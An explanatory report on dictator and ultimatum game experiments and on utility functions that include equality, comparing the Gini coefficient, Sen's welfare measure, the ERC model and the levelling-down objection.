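# Utility functions that value equality in economic games: the Gini coefficient, the ERC model and inequity aversion

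## Dictator and ultimatum games and the preferences they reveal

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists and psychologists have run them many times since the 1980s, usually with anonymous strangers, and the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people want only money for themselves. Many players in the dictator game give money away voluntarily, and many in the ultimatum game reject offers even though they then get nothing. One type of explanation is that people care about equality as well as money. Including that concern in a utility function, the mathematical description of what a person wants, requires a measure of equality. One possible measure is the Gini coefficient, which is often used in statistics on national income. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels used a player's own share of the total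 in their ERC model (short for equity, reciprocity and competition), while Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used the differences between players' payoffs.

### Two games with a pie of 10

In both games the experimenter provides a sum of money, called the pie, which we'll take to be 10 dollars. In the dictator game the first player, the dictator, decides how much to give a recipient, who has no move. If the dictator gives 3 dollars, the payoffs are 7 and 3. In the ultimatum game the first player, the proposer, offers a split of the pie, and the second player, the responder, accepts or rejects it. The players receive the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise.

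Suppose that both players care only about their own money, and that each knows this about the other. In the dictator game, the dictator then keeps all 10 dollars, because giving any away would only reduce the dictator's own payoff. The ultimatum game can be solved by backward induction, which means solving the last move first. A responder who is offered *y* gets *y* by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so the responder accepts any positive offer and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0. The proposer foresees this, offers one cent or perhaps nothing, and keeps practically all the money.

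Without backward induction, every division of the pie is a possible equilibrium, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Take a responder who plans to accept 4 or more and reject anything less, and a proposer who offers 4. Neither can gain by changing plans alone: a lower offer earns the proposer nothing, a higher one leaves the proposer with less, and rejecting the 4 costs the responder 4. The same is true of any other threshold. Backward induction removes these equilibria because the responder's threat to reject low offers is not credible. A responder who wants only money will accept an offer of 1, whatever the plan was. So a real responder who rejects 1 is carrying out a threat that a player interested only in money would drop.

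### The first experiment and the usual findings

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports an experiment in which, in the simple version, proposers divided 4 or 10 marks. According to lecture slides by Falk, *Bargaining experiments*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split, and the average offer was 37% of the total. When experienced players played a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Experience may have made proposers a little greedier, but their average offer was still far above the smallest possible amount.

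The 1982 paper also contained a second game, which is rarely cited. The first player sorted 5 black and 9 white chips into two bundles, and the second player chose one. Every chip was worth 2 to the first player, while the second player valued black chips at 2 and white chips at 1. If both players want only money, the first separates the chips by colour, the second takes the black bundle, and they earn 18 and 10. The second player could punish this split by taking the white bundle, giving up 1 to reduce the first player's earnings to 10. The self-interested prediction did much better in this game than in the ultimatum game, as van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) report in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. They suggest that an unfair ultimatum offer is obvious, while spotting an unfair division of the chips takes some arithmetic. If they are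 right, people show the strongest taste for equality when inequality is easiest to see.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern in the simple game. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. The overall rejection rate understates how often responders reject low offers, because proposers seldom make them. Of 875 offers that Falk tabulates from several well-known experiments, 71% lay between 40% and 50% of the pie and under 4% lay below 20%. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero once the offer drops below 20%.

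*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis and the usual reference for dictators, found that they gave 28.3% of the pie on average and that 64% gave something. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites these figures and adds that the self-interested prediction is right for a sizeable number of players. In Engel's data, it is right for the more than a third of dictators who gave nothing. Other summaries put average giving at around 20%. In a typical experiment with a $10 pie, dictators give $2 or $3 on average and ultimatum proposers offer about $4.

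### Utility that depends on someone else's money

A player who cares only about their own payoff, *x*₁, has a utility function of the form *U*(*x*₁). In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) say that a person has social preferences if the function also includes at least one other player's payoff, as in *U*(*x*₁, *x*₂). Under this definition, utility can either rise or fall as the other player's payoff increases.

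Choices in the two games show how a player's utility function ranks the possible payoffs. In each pair below, the chooser's own payoff comes first. A dictator who gives 3 out of 10 ranks (7, 3) at least as high as every other available split, including (10, 0). A responder who rejects an offer of 3 out of 10 ranks (0, 0) at least as high as (3, 7). A utility function that depends only on the player's own money, and rises with it, cannot produce either ranking.

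These results only require dropping the assumption that a player's utility function *U* depends on a single payoff, and they do not seem to refute game theory. Güth has said that they do, according to van Damme and colleagues, who disagree. The axioms of utility theory require a player's preferences over outcomes to be consistent, but allow them to depend on what others get. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, made the simplifying assumption that everyone pursues money so that they could work on another problem. Backward induction also works when *U* includes both payoffs. The responder accepts *y* if *U*(*y*, 10 − *y*) is at least *U*(0, 0), and the proposer picks the best offer given that rule.

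Inferring preferences from choices in this way is safe only if the choices have no other motive. Someone who shares a bonus with a colleague may like equality, or may expect a favour in return or want a reputation for decency. Experimenters therefore have people play once and anonymously, so that giving money away can't earn them a later favour or a better reputation. Fehr and Charness call this a conservative strategy and concede that it strips out important parts of social life. The anonymity is usually only between the players, and the experimenter may still be able to see who gave what. Mistakes could also explain some choices, perhaps including a responder's rejection of a few cents. But people should make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake, and Güth and Kocher argue that responders reject substantial unequal offers far too often for error to be the reason.

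The two rankings above are puzzling together because the dictator who gives 3 dollars pays to raise another person's payoff, while the responder who rejects 3 dollars gives up that amount to lower the proposer's payoff by 7. Simple altruism, a fixed positive weight on the other's money, explains the dictator but not the responder, and simple spite explains the responder but not the dictator. A taste for equality can explain both, since the gift and the rejection each bring the two payoffs closer together. That is the main attraction of the equality models. Fehr and Charness think such models go a long way towards reconciling the evidence, but add that this does not yet make them empirically correct.

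### Outcomes or intentions

Another possible explanation for rejecting 3 is that the responder objects to being offered so little by someone who could have offered 5, and may not particularly mind ending up with 3 against 7. In an outcome-based model, utility depends only on how much each player gets, while in an intention-based model it also depends on how the split came about, particularly on what the players believe about each other's kindness.

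To separate a responder's dislike of an unequal result from their reaction to the person behind it, an experimenter can hold the payoffs fixed and change how they arise. Suppose the proposer gets 9 and the responder gets 1. An outcome-based utility function gives this split the same value whether the proposer chose it, a lottery drew it, or the rules allowed nothing fairer, so the responder should give the same answer in every case. Van Damme and colleagues report that responders are more likely to accept the split when it results from chance or when the rules force the proposer to be unfair. They take this as a rejection of purely outcome-based models, though they allow that such models may still be useful. This suggests that ultimatum rejections reflect both motives, and that fitting a model to rejections alone will attribute them entirely to a dislike of inequality.

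The dictator game rules out reciprocity as a motive, because the recipient has done nothing, kind or unkind, that the dictator could respond to. Beliefs can still affect giving, though, because a dictator may give to avoid the guilt of disappointing a recipient who expects something.

### Taking away the fear of rejection

An ultimatum offer of 4 out of 10 might come from a proposer who likes equality, or from a selfish one who expects responders to reject smaller offers. Suppose that responders always accept 5. Then an offer of 3, which leaves the proposer 7 if accepted, earns more on average than the equal split only if responders accept it more than about 71% of the time. For an offer of 2, the threshold is 62.5%. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often responders actually reject, proposers earn the most by offering an equal split or around 40%. So a selfish proposer who predicts responders'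 behavior well would act much like the average proposer in the data.

The dictator game removes this motive. The first player again divides a pie with a stranger, but the stranger can't veto the split. If fairness alone explained ultimatum offers, players would offer the same amounts in both games. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* by running both games with and without real payment. When they paid the players, outcomes in the two games differed significantly, and doubling the money did not change this. According to Falk's summary, paid dictators most often gave nothing, although a second group gave about half.

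A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, compares 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results. The average offers were 41.5% and 25.3%, or 42.6% and 30.6% after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour some results over others. The paper uses the term "strategic gift" for the extra amount that proposers offer to avoid rejection. On these figures it is 1.2 to 1.6 dollars out of 10, which leaves 2.5 to 3 dollars that people give without any threat of rejection. This estimate is crude because the two averages come from different people in different studies. The gap between the games also varies by country. On one index of economic development, the predicted gap was nearly 18 percentage points in the most developed country in the sample and only 6 in the least developed, where it was not statistically significant.

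The impunity game, which Falk also describes, suggests that the generosity remaining in the dictator game is fragile. The responder can reject an offer, but this forfeits only the responder's share, and the proposer keeps the rest. In the last five rounds of that experiment, every offer was the self-interested one. A proposer in this game is in much the same financial position as a dictator, so a stable taste for equality should have produced some giving there too. The players had several rounds to get used to the situation, which may partly explain the result, but it is still a reason not to treat the 2 or 3 dollars that the average dictator gives as a fixed preference for fairness.

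### Equality as a gap, a ratio and a share

Suppose, though, that some players do care about equality of outcomes. The simplest measure of inequality in a split of 7 and 3 dollars is the gap, 7 − 3 = 4 dollars. The Gini coefficient turns this gap into a ratio by adding up the payoff gaps over all pairs of players and dividing by the number of players times the pie. Two players form only one pair, so the coefficient is 4 / (2 × 10) = 0.2, where 0 would mean full equality. A third measure compares each player's share of the pie, 0.7 or 0.3, with the equal share of 0.5.

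For a single split it hardly matters which measure one uses. The differences appear when the amounts change.

| Payoffs | Gap | Gini coefficient | Own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 70 and 30 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 17 and 13 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

Multiplying both payoffs by ten makes the gap ten times as large but doesn't change the ratio or the shares. Giving each player an extra 10 dollars leaves the gap at 4, while the Gini coefficient falls by two thirds and the shares move towards one half. The last row shows the result of a rejected ultimatum offer. The gap there is zero, but the other two measures divide by the total payoff, which is also zero, so a modeller who uses them has to decide by convention that two people with nothing are equal.

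The Gini coefficient is also a single number for the whole group. If one player has 7 and the other has 3, it is 0.2 for both, although most people would probably consider these very different positions. The players' own shares do differ, at 0.7 for the player who is ahead and 0.3 for the player who is behind.

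## The Gini coefficient as part of a person's utility

With more than two players there are several payoff gaps, and the Gini coefficient adds them up. Write *x*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff, *n* for the number of players and *c* for the pie. Then

*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs of players) / (*n* × *c*).

Chen and Hooker (2020) use this form in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calculates the same number differently, by averaging the absolute difference over every possible pairing of incomes, including each income with itself, and dividing by twice the mean income.

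CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* gives the example of three people with 2, 4 and 12 dollars. The gaps between them are 2, 8 and 10, which add up to 20, and *n* × *c* is 3 × 18 = 54, so *G* is 20/54, or about 0.37. The handbook's method averages the differences over all nine pairings, which gives 40/9. Dividing that by 12, twice the mean, also gives about 0.37.

### The coefficient in small groups

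As with two players, *G* stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by the same number or if two players swap payoffs. *G* is 0 when everyone has the same amount and highest when one player has the whole pie. There are then *n* − 1 gaps of size *c*, so *G* = (*n* − 1)/*n*. The maximum is therefore 0.5 for two players, 0.67 for three and close to 1 only in large groups.

The maximum of the uncorrected Gini coefficient depends on the size of the group, which some economists dislike. Stark (2024), in *A Note on Sen's Representation of the Gini Coefficient*, traces the problem to Amartya Sen's interpretation, in which the poorer person in each pair suffers in proportion to the gap and *G* reflects the total suffering. The richest person has nobody to envy, so Stark averages over the other *n* − 1 people. This multiplies the coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1) and makes the maximum exactly 1. CORE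 Econ's definition has the same effect, and gives 0.56 for the three people above. In a model of a single game the choice hardly matters, since a larger weight on the uncorrected coefficient gives the same utility. It does matter if a researcher estimates a weight in a two-player game and applies it to a group of five. This report uses the uncorrected version from here on.

The convention that players with nothing are equal does not follow from the formula. If two players have one cent each, the coefficient is 0, but if one has two cents and the other has nothing, it is 0.5, and these values stay the same as the amounts shrink proportionally towards zero. The convention is reasonable, but the utility of a rejected ultimatum offer depends on it, because rejection leaves both players with nothing.

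For two players the formula simplifies. Player 1's own share is σ₁ = *x*₁/*c*, and player 2's is 1 − σ₁, so

*G* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / 2*c* = |σ₁ − (1 − σ₁)| / 2 = |σ₁ − 1/2|.

The Gini coefficient, *G*, of a two-player split is the distance between either player's share and one half. With three players, one player's share no longer determines *G*. A player with 6 dollars out of 18 has an equal share whether the other two have 6 each or 12 and 0, but *G* is 0 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

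### The transfer principle

Under the transfer principle, also called the Pigou-Dalton principle, inequality must fall when a richer player gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. Almost every standard index of income inequality satisfies this principle.

The effect of a transfer on *G* depends on how many ranks it crosses. If the players are ranked from poorest (1) to richest (*n*), the player at rank *r* is the richer one in *r* − 1 pairs and the poorer one in *n* − *r* pairs. That player's payoff therefore has a weight of (*r* − 1) − (*n* − *r*) = 2*r* − *n* − 1 in the sum of gaps. With five players, the weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so moving a dollar down one rank lowers the sum by 2, and moving it down four ranks lowers it by 8. If the payoffs are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, the coefficient is 80/250 = 0.32. Transferring a dollar from the richest player to the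 poorest reduces it to 0.288.

The effect of a transfer on *G* depends on how many ranks it crosses, not on how poor the recipient is. In the same group, *G* falls to 0.312 whether the player with 18 gives a dollar to the player with 14 or the player with 6 gives a dollar to the player with 2. Chen and Hooker think this makes equality a poor stand-in for fairness, because such an index can change by the same amount when money moves among millionaires as when it goes to the very poor.

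The principle only covers changes that keep the total fixed. When the total grows, *G* can fall even if the extra income goes to someone richer than average, according to a finding by Frank Cowell and Emmanuel Flachaire reported in Dialogues économiques, a magazine of the Aix-Marseille School of Economics. For example, payoffs of 1, 8 and 9 have a mean of 6 and a *G* of 0.30. If the player with 8 gains a dollar, the gap to the richest player shrinks by a dollar and the gap to the poorest grows by a dollar. The gaps still add up to the same amount but the total payoff is larger, so *G* falls to 0.28. It is debatable whether this counts as less inequality, because the poorest player is now further behind the middle player.

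Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, compares two groups of four people. In the first, three people have 10 and one has 1, and in the second, one person has 10 and three have 1. The gaps between pairs of people add up to 27 in both groups, but the second group has much less in total, so its Gini coefficient is 0.52, against 0.22 for the first. Wei grants that the second group is further from equality in one sense, but finds something especially bad about the first, where one person bears all of the disadvantage. A person who shares that reaction may want something other than a low Gini coefficient.

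### Sen's welfare measure

*Real National Income* (Sen, 1976) multiplies mean income by (1 − *G*) to compare societies that differ in both wealth and equality. A society with a mean income of 6 and a Gini coefficient of 0.37 scores about 3.8, the same as a society in which everyone has 3.8.

The score, the mean times (1 − *G*), is the average of the lower of two incomes drawn at random, where the same person can be drawn twice. The World Bank handbook calls this the Sen mean. With incomes of 2, 4 and 12, the lower income is 2 in five of the nine possible draws, 4 in three and 12 in one, so the average is 34/9, or about 3.8.

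For two people, the measure equals three quarters of the poorer income plus one quarter of the richer one, so a split of 7 and 3 scores 4. Stark shows that the corrected coefficient, which is twice as large for two people, makes the score equal to the poorer income alone, here 3. The measure is then the same as maximin, the rule associated with John Rawls of judging a distribution by its worst-off member. With two people, giving more weight to inequality therefore moves the measure gradually toward the poorer person's income.

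### From ranking societies to one person's utility

Sen's measure ranks whole societies from the outside, and the person doing the ranking has no income in any of them. A player in a dictator game does, and presumably cares about it. Replacing mean income with the player's own payoff turns the measure into a utility function for one person. (Another way to connect the two levels is to add up the utilities of inequity-averse individuals, from which Schmidt and Wichardt (2018) derive a Gini term in social welfare.)

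Researchers have mostly estimated such functions from hypothetical choices. In *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005) had people choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. The two motives are easy to confuse because someone who doesn't know their future position in a society may prefer an equal one out of caution. Most participants were inequality-averse as individuals, meaning they would give up income to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality.

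Burone and Leites (2021), in *Self-centered and non-self-centered inequality aversion matter*, embed this approach in a more general function:

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × RD^(−*a*) × RA^(−*b*) × Φ^(−*γ*).

RD, or relative deprivation, adds up how far richer people are ahead of person *i*, as a proportion of *i*'s income. RA, or relative affluence, adds up how far poorer people are behind *i*, also as a proportion of *i*'s income. Both measures are self-centred, since they leave out gaps among the other people. Φ is an index for the whole society, such as the Gini coefficient, and it stays the same if two people swap incomes. According to Burone and Leites, the Carlsson model is the special case in which *a* and *b* are zero and Φ is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of incomes divided by their mean. If *γ* is zero instead, the model is analogous to Fehr and Schmidt's.

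The exponent *γ* can be read as an elasticity, so a 1% cut in the index is worth roughly *γ*% of the person's income. At *γ* = 0.2, for example, halving the index would make up for an income loss of about 13%.

Burone and Leites asked first-year economics and administration students in Uruguay to choose between 27 pairs of societies in which a grandchild might live 60 years later. Some pairs traded the grandchild's income against overall inequality. Others held income and overall inequality constant and changed only the grandchild's rank, to separate the self-centred motive from the dislike of overall inequality. Most students disliked inequality in the society as a whole, and a minority seemed to like it. For the majority, willingness to pay for equality depended heavily on the grandchild's position. For a smaller group, position made no difference, and these students would pay more to reduce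 overall inequality. Burone and Leites conclude that earlier estimates that left out the self-centred motive were probably biased.

There are two reasons not to apply these estimates directly to laboratory games. First, people may want their grandchildren to live in an equal society because they expect it to have less violence or better institutions, as Burone and Leites acknowledge, and splitting 10 dollars with a stranger has no such effects. Second, the utility function fails at perfect equality. When Φ is zero, Φ^(−*γ*) is infinite for any positive *γ*, so the function implies that a person would prefer one cent each to a split of 1,000 and 999 dollars. This doesn't matter in a survey where every society is somewhat unequal, but in a dictator game the equal split is usually available.

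Two simpler forms avoid this problem. They are illustrations, chosen to be easy to work with:

- subtracted: *U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *kG*
- multiplied: *U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(1 − *λG*)

In the subtracted form, *k* is an amount of money. A player with *k* = 5 would pay 1 dollar to bring the coefficient down from 0.2 to 0. In the multiplied form, *λ* is a pure number, and inequality lowers the player's utility by a percentage of their payoff. At *λ* = 1, the average of this utility over all players is Sen's measure.

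| Payoffs | *G* | Subtracted, *k* = 5 | Multiplied, *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.2 | 6 and 2 | 5.6 and 2.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.2 | 69 and 29 | 56 and 24 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The forms differ most when the stakes change. If the pie grows from 10 to 100 dollars, the subtracted penalty stays at 1 dollar, which is now trivial next to the payoffs, so the player becomes more selfish. Under the multiplied form, every utility rises tenfold and the player ranks the possible splits as before. Choosing between the forms therefore involves an assumption about how people behave when more money is at stake.

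In both forms, unlike in self-centred measures, a player's utility depends on inequality between the other players. A player with 6 dollars whose two companions have 12 dollars and nothing would pay to see them get 6 each, even though the player already has an equal share. At *k* = 5, this change is worth about 2.20 dollars to the player.

### Levelling down

Now go back to judging the group as a whole, and let *λ* vary. Multiplying the total payoff by (1 − *λG*) gives

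*W* = *c*(1 − *λG*) = *c* − (*λ*/*n*) × (sum of gaps).

If the richest player gains a dollar and nobody else's payoff changes, the pie grows by 1 and each of the *n* − 1 gaps below that player also grows by 1. *W* therefore changes by 1 − *λ*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is negative when

*λ* > *n*/(*n* − 1).

The threshold is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. When *λ* is above it, *W* falls if the richest player gains and no one else loses, and rises if some of the richest player's money is destroyed. With payoffs of 2, 4 and 12 and *λ* = 2, *W* is about 4.7. Destroying 8 of the 12 dollars raises it to 7.3, although no one is better off.

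At Sen's *λ* = 1, an extra dollar for the richest person cannot lower *W*, but it adds only 1/*n*, which is close to zero in a large society. Chen and Hooker discuss the same product of total and (1 − *G*) as an objective that Eisenhandler and Tzur proposed in 2019. It is easy to compute because the total cancels out of *G*'s denominator, but they ask why this balance between equality and efficiency should suit every application. Carlsson and colleagues' model also allows social welfare to fall as a person's income rises, once that income is high enough.

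Wei gives an example in which three intuitive preferences form a cycle: (6, 6) over (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) over (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) over (6, 7) because neither is equal and the first has the larger total. Any fixed *λ* breaks the cycle. With *λ* = 0.5 the best of the three is (5, 9), with *λ* = 1 it is (6, 7), and with *λ* = 3, which is above the threshold, it is (6, 6). Only the choice of (6, 6) gives up a dollar that one player could have had at no loss to the other.

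Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it goes back to Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991). It is an objection to the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. As Lang summarises it in *Levelling down revisited*, the badness of inequality would then disappear however equality came about, including by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone.

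One reply is to keep *λ* below the threshold, so that a person cares about equality but never enough to think that burning the richest player's money is an improvement overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory can also be implausible in what it counts as making an outcome better. When the money burns, (1 − *λG*) still goes up even if *W* goes down, and Parfit objects that nothing should have gone up. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection, but only if they accept that an outcome can be better in one respect while being better for nobody.

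The objection has much less force as a criticism of a personal utility function. With either Gini utility and any positive *k* or *λ*, a player who has some money but less than the richest player gains utility when the richest player loses money, as long as the loss doesn't leave the richest player below anyone else. At *λ* = 1, someone with 3 dollars facing someone with 7 has a utility of 2.4, which rises to 3 if the other player loses 4 dollars. This preference may be unattractive, but ultimatum responders who turn down 3 dollars so that the proposer loses 7 seem to have something like it. A model that ruled it out would have trouble explaining these rejections, which are the best-known result in the field.

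In a two-player game with the multiplied form, the threshold still matters for the richer player, who always welcomes an extra dollar of their own if *λ* is at most 2. If *λ* is larger, there is a point beyond which they would rather throw the dollar away. Few people probably care that much about equality, which is a reason to treat 2 as a rough upper limit for *λ* with two players.

### Whether people's judgments of inequality fit the Gini coefficient

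A Gini term is only a plausible part of someone's utility if that person's idea of inequality resembles the Gini coefficient. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, tested this on 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Respondents compared pairs of income distributions for five people who differed only in income, and said which distribution was less unequal or that there was no difference. In each pair, the second distribution was the first with one unit of income moved from a richer person to a poorer one. Anyone who accepts the transfer principle should always pick the second.

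Respondents judged that the transfer had reduced inequality in 38% of cases, saw no difference in 42%, and thought it had increased inequality in 20%. The 38% figure understates support for the principle, since only the last 20% of answers contradict a weak version of it, on which a transfer never increases inequality.

Some of the answers were also just noise. Aymeric and Magdalou included four test questions per person in which one distribution was perfectly equal, and respondents got only 62% of these right. The 448 people who got all four right accepted 52% of the transfers. Their answers depended on who gave and who received:

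| Transfer of one unit | Less unequal | No difference | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| From someone else to the poorest | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| From the richest to someone else | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Between the three in the middle | 39% | 42% | 18% |

Aymeric and Magdalou explain the low figure in the last row with an example of four people who have 1, 2, 5 and 6 units. If the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 2, the gap between them narrows, but the poorest person falls further behind the second poorest and the richest contributes nothing. The Gini coefficient drops from 0.32 to 0.29, but a reasonable person could still deny that the group has become more equal.

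Part of the pattern may arise because transfers in the middle cross fewer ranks than a transfer from the richest to the poorest, and so change *G* by less. Respondents who roughly agree with the Gini coefficient might overlook these small changes. That can't explain the difference between the second and third rows, because those transfers cross the same number of ranks on average. People do seem to give extra importance to helping the poorest, which the Gini coefficient does not capture.

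Describing the transfers in words raised acceptance to 48% in the full sample, and to 63% among those who found the questions clear. In earlier questionnaires that Aymeric and Magdalou review, only 10% to 26% of students gave answers consistent with the principle on every question.

The second half of the study fitted welfare functions to each person's answers. One candidate was the extended Gini, a family that includes Sen's measure. It computes a weighted average of incomes in which the weights depend only on rank. The person at rank *r*, counting from the poorest, gets the weight

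((*n* − *r* + 1)/*n*)^*η* − ((*n* − *r*)/*n*)^*η*.

At *η* = 1 everyone counts equally and the result is mean income. At *η* = 2 the result is the mean times (1 − *G*), and the weights for five people, from poorest to richest, are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. At *η* = 3 the poorest person's weight rises to 0.49. The other candidate was a utilitarian function, which averages a power function of each income. Under this function, an extra unit is worth less to people who already have a lot, whatever their ranks.

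Among the 448 people who passed the test questions, the extended Gini fitted better for about 70% and the utilitarian function for under 20%. The median *η* was 2.23 or 2.04, depending on the estimation algorithm, which is close to the Gini value of 2. Individual values varied widely, though. By the first algorithm, a quarter of the people were below 1.31, meaning they were nearly indifferent to inequality, and a quarter were above 6.31, meaning they cared almost exclusively about the poorest.

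The formula with a single *η* also forces the weights to rise or fall steadily with rank. When Aymeric and Magdalou let each person's weights take any pattern, one algorithm found weights consistent with the transfer principle for only 10% of people, and the other for 36%. This gap suggests that 40 answers per person are too few to estimate individual weights very precisely. But even by the higher figure, almost two thirds of people had weights that don't fit the family of measures that includes the Gini coefficient.

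The medians were again close to it. By the second algorithm, they imply weights of 0.38, 0.24, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.01. This "median individual" combines many people's answers and may not resemble any of those people. The working paper's abstract described the match as almost perfect, but the journal version, Aymeric and Magdalou (2025), changed this to good, which seems fairer.

A Gini term might therefore predict average behaviour in games reasonably well while being wrong about most individuals. The respondents were also outside observers with no money at stake, so their answers don't show whether they would pay anything to reduce inequality. Most of the disagreement about transfers can't arise in a two-player game, because the only possible transfer is between the richest and the poorest player, but it becomes a problem when there is a third player.

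## The ERC model: own payoff and own share of the total

In Bolton and Ockenfels's ERC model, a player's utility depends only on their own payoff and their share of the total. Unlike the Gini coefficient, the model leaves out the gaps among the other players' payoffs. This makes little difference with two players, but with three or more, ERC and the Gini coefficient measure equality differently.

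Bolton and Ockenfels circulated the model in a working paper, *A Theory of Equity, Reciprocity, and Competition* (1997), and published it as *ERC* (2000). Equity, reciprocity and competition refer to three groups of experiments that they wanted a single function to cover. Equity seems to matter in games such as the dictator and ultimatum games, people seem to return favours in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and sellers seem to care only about money in markets where they compete on price.

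### Bolton's comparative model

Bolton (1991) had already tried a simpler version in *A Comparative Model of Bargaining*, which assumed that people bargain over "absolute" money, which is cash, and "relative" money, which depends on the disparity between the players' cash. Hartig (2011), in the doctoral thesis *Essays on Social Preferences*, writes the function as *U*(*x*₁, *x*₁/*x*₂), where the ratio counts as 1 if both players get nothing. Utility rises with the player's own cash. It also rises with the ratio until the two players have equal amounts, after which the ratio has no effect.

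Bolton designed this function for games in which players take turns making offers and the pie shrinks after each rejection. According to Hartig, players in experiments with these games often made counteroffers that left them with less than they had just refused. Suppose the pie is 10 dollars in the first round and 5 in the second. A player rejects an offer of 3 dollars and then proposes an equal split, which brings in 2.50 at most. This is a mistake for a player who wants only money. In Bolton's model, it may be worth giving up 50 cents to raise the ratio of the player's own payoff to the other player's from 3/7 to 1.

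The weakness of the 1991 model is that being ahead does not lower a player's utility. A dictator is never behind, so a dictator in the model keeps everything, but the dictator experiments of 1994 showed that many people don't. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, point out that utility in this model never rises with the other player's payoff, which is the opposite of altruism. Bolton and Ockenfels therefore made being ahead lower utility as well. They also replaced the ratio between two players with a share of the total, which works for groups of any size, and assumed that players do not know each other's preferences.

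### The motivation function

Bolton and Ockenfels call a player's utility function a motivation function and write it as

*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ = *x*ᵢ/*c* if *c* > 0, and σᵢ = 1/*n* if *c* = 0.

Using these two variables is an assumption, although a weak one with two players. If a player has 3 dollars and a share of 0.3, the total is 10 dollars and the other player has 7, so the payoff and the share together contain the same information as the two payoffs. The exception is a player with nothing, whose share is 0 whether the other player has 1 dollar or 1,000, so an ERC player is indifferent between the two cases.

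With three players the assumption is much stronger, because it makes a player with 6 dollars out of 18 indifferent to whether the others have 6 each or 12 and 0. Hartig traces this assumption to experiments. In a three-person ultimatum game, players showed little concern for a third person who had no move, and in the "solidarity game" of Selten and Ockenfels, the amount that winners gave to losers hardly depended on how many losers there were. ERC is also outcome-based, so intentions don't affect a player's utility.

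Bolton and Ockenfels then assume that, at a given share, more money is at least as good as less. An ERC player therefore never prefers 3 dollars each to 5 dollars each. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) write that a player choosing between two options with the same share acts like someone who wants only money. The phrase "at least as good" also allows for a player who cares only about the share and is indifferent between 3 dollars each and 5 dollars each. The function is also concave in money, so an extra dollar is never worth more to a rich player than to a poor one with the same share.

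The ERC model brings in equality by assuming that, at a given payoff, a player likes an equal share best and each further step away from it hurts more than the one before. A player with 5 dollars would like the other player to have 5 as well, and regards both 1 and 9 as worse. This excludes altruists, who would prefer the other player to have 9, and people who enjoy being ahead, who would prefer 1. It also implies levelling down, since an ERC player would cancel a stranger's windfall if doing so cost nothing.

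In the ERC model, people differ in how much money they would give up for a more equal share, and some may not care about the share at all. Without these differences, the model could hardly fit the data from dictator games, where some people give nothing and others give half.

### Why two people with nothing have equal shares

When a responder rejects an ultimatum offer, the total is zero, so the share needs a convention, as the Gini coefficient does. Bolton and Ockenfels set the share to 1/*n*, which makes rejection an outcome with no money and perfect equality. A responder can then prefer rejection to a small and unequal offer. If they had set the share to 0, rejection would leave the responder with no money and the share furthest below an equal one, and no responder in the model would ever reject an offer.

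Setting each player's share to 1/*n* when all payoffs are zero seems natural if both payoffs shrink to zero from an equal split. But if they shrink proportionally from a split of 8 and 2, the responder's share stays at 0.2 until the payoffs reach zero, where it jumps to 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt describe two games in which this jump causes problems.

They credit Colin Camerer with one of them, a version of the ultimatum game in which a rejection shrinks both payoffs to 10% of the proposal instead of wiping them out. A responder offered 2 dollars out of 10 can accept, or reject and get 20 cents while the proposer gets 80. The responder's share of the total is 0.2 either way, so an ERC player who cares at all about money accepts, and would accept any other positive offer too. The same holds if the rejected payoffs are 1% of the proposal, or 0.01%. It would be very surprising if people who turn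 down 2 dollars in the ordinary game all accepted it because a rejection paid a fraction of a cent instead of nothing.

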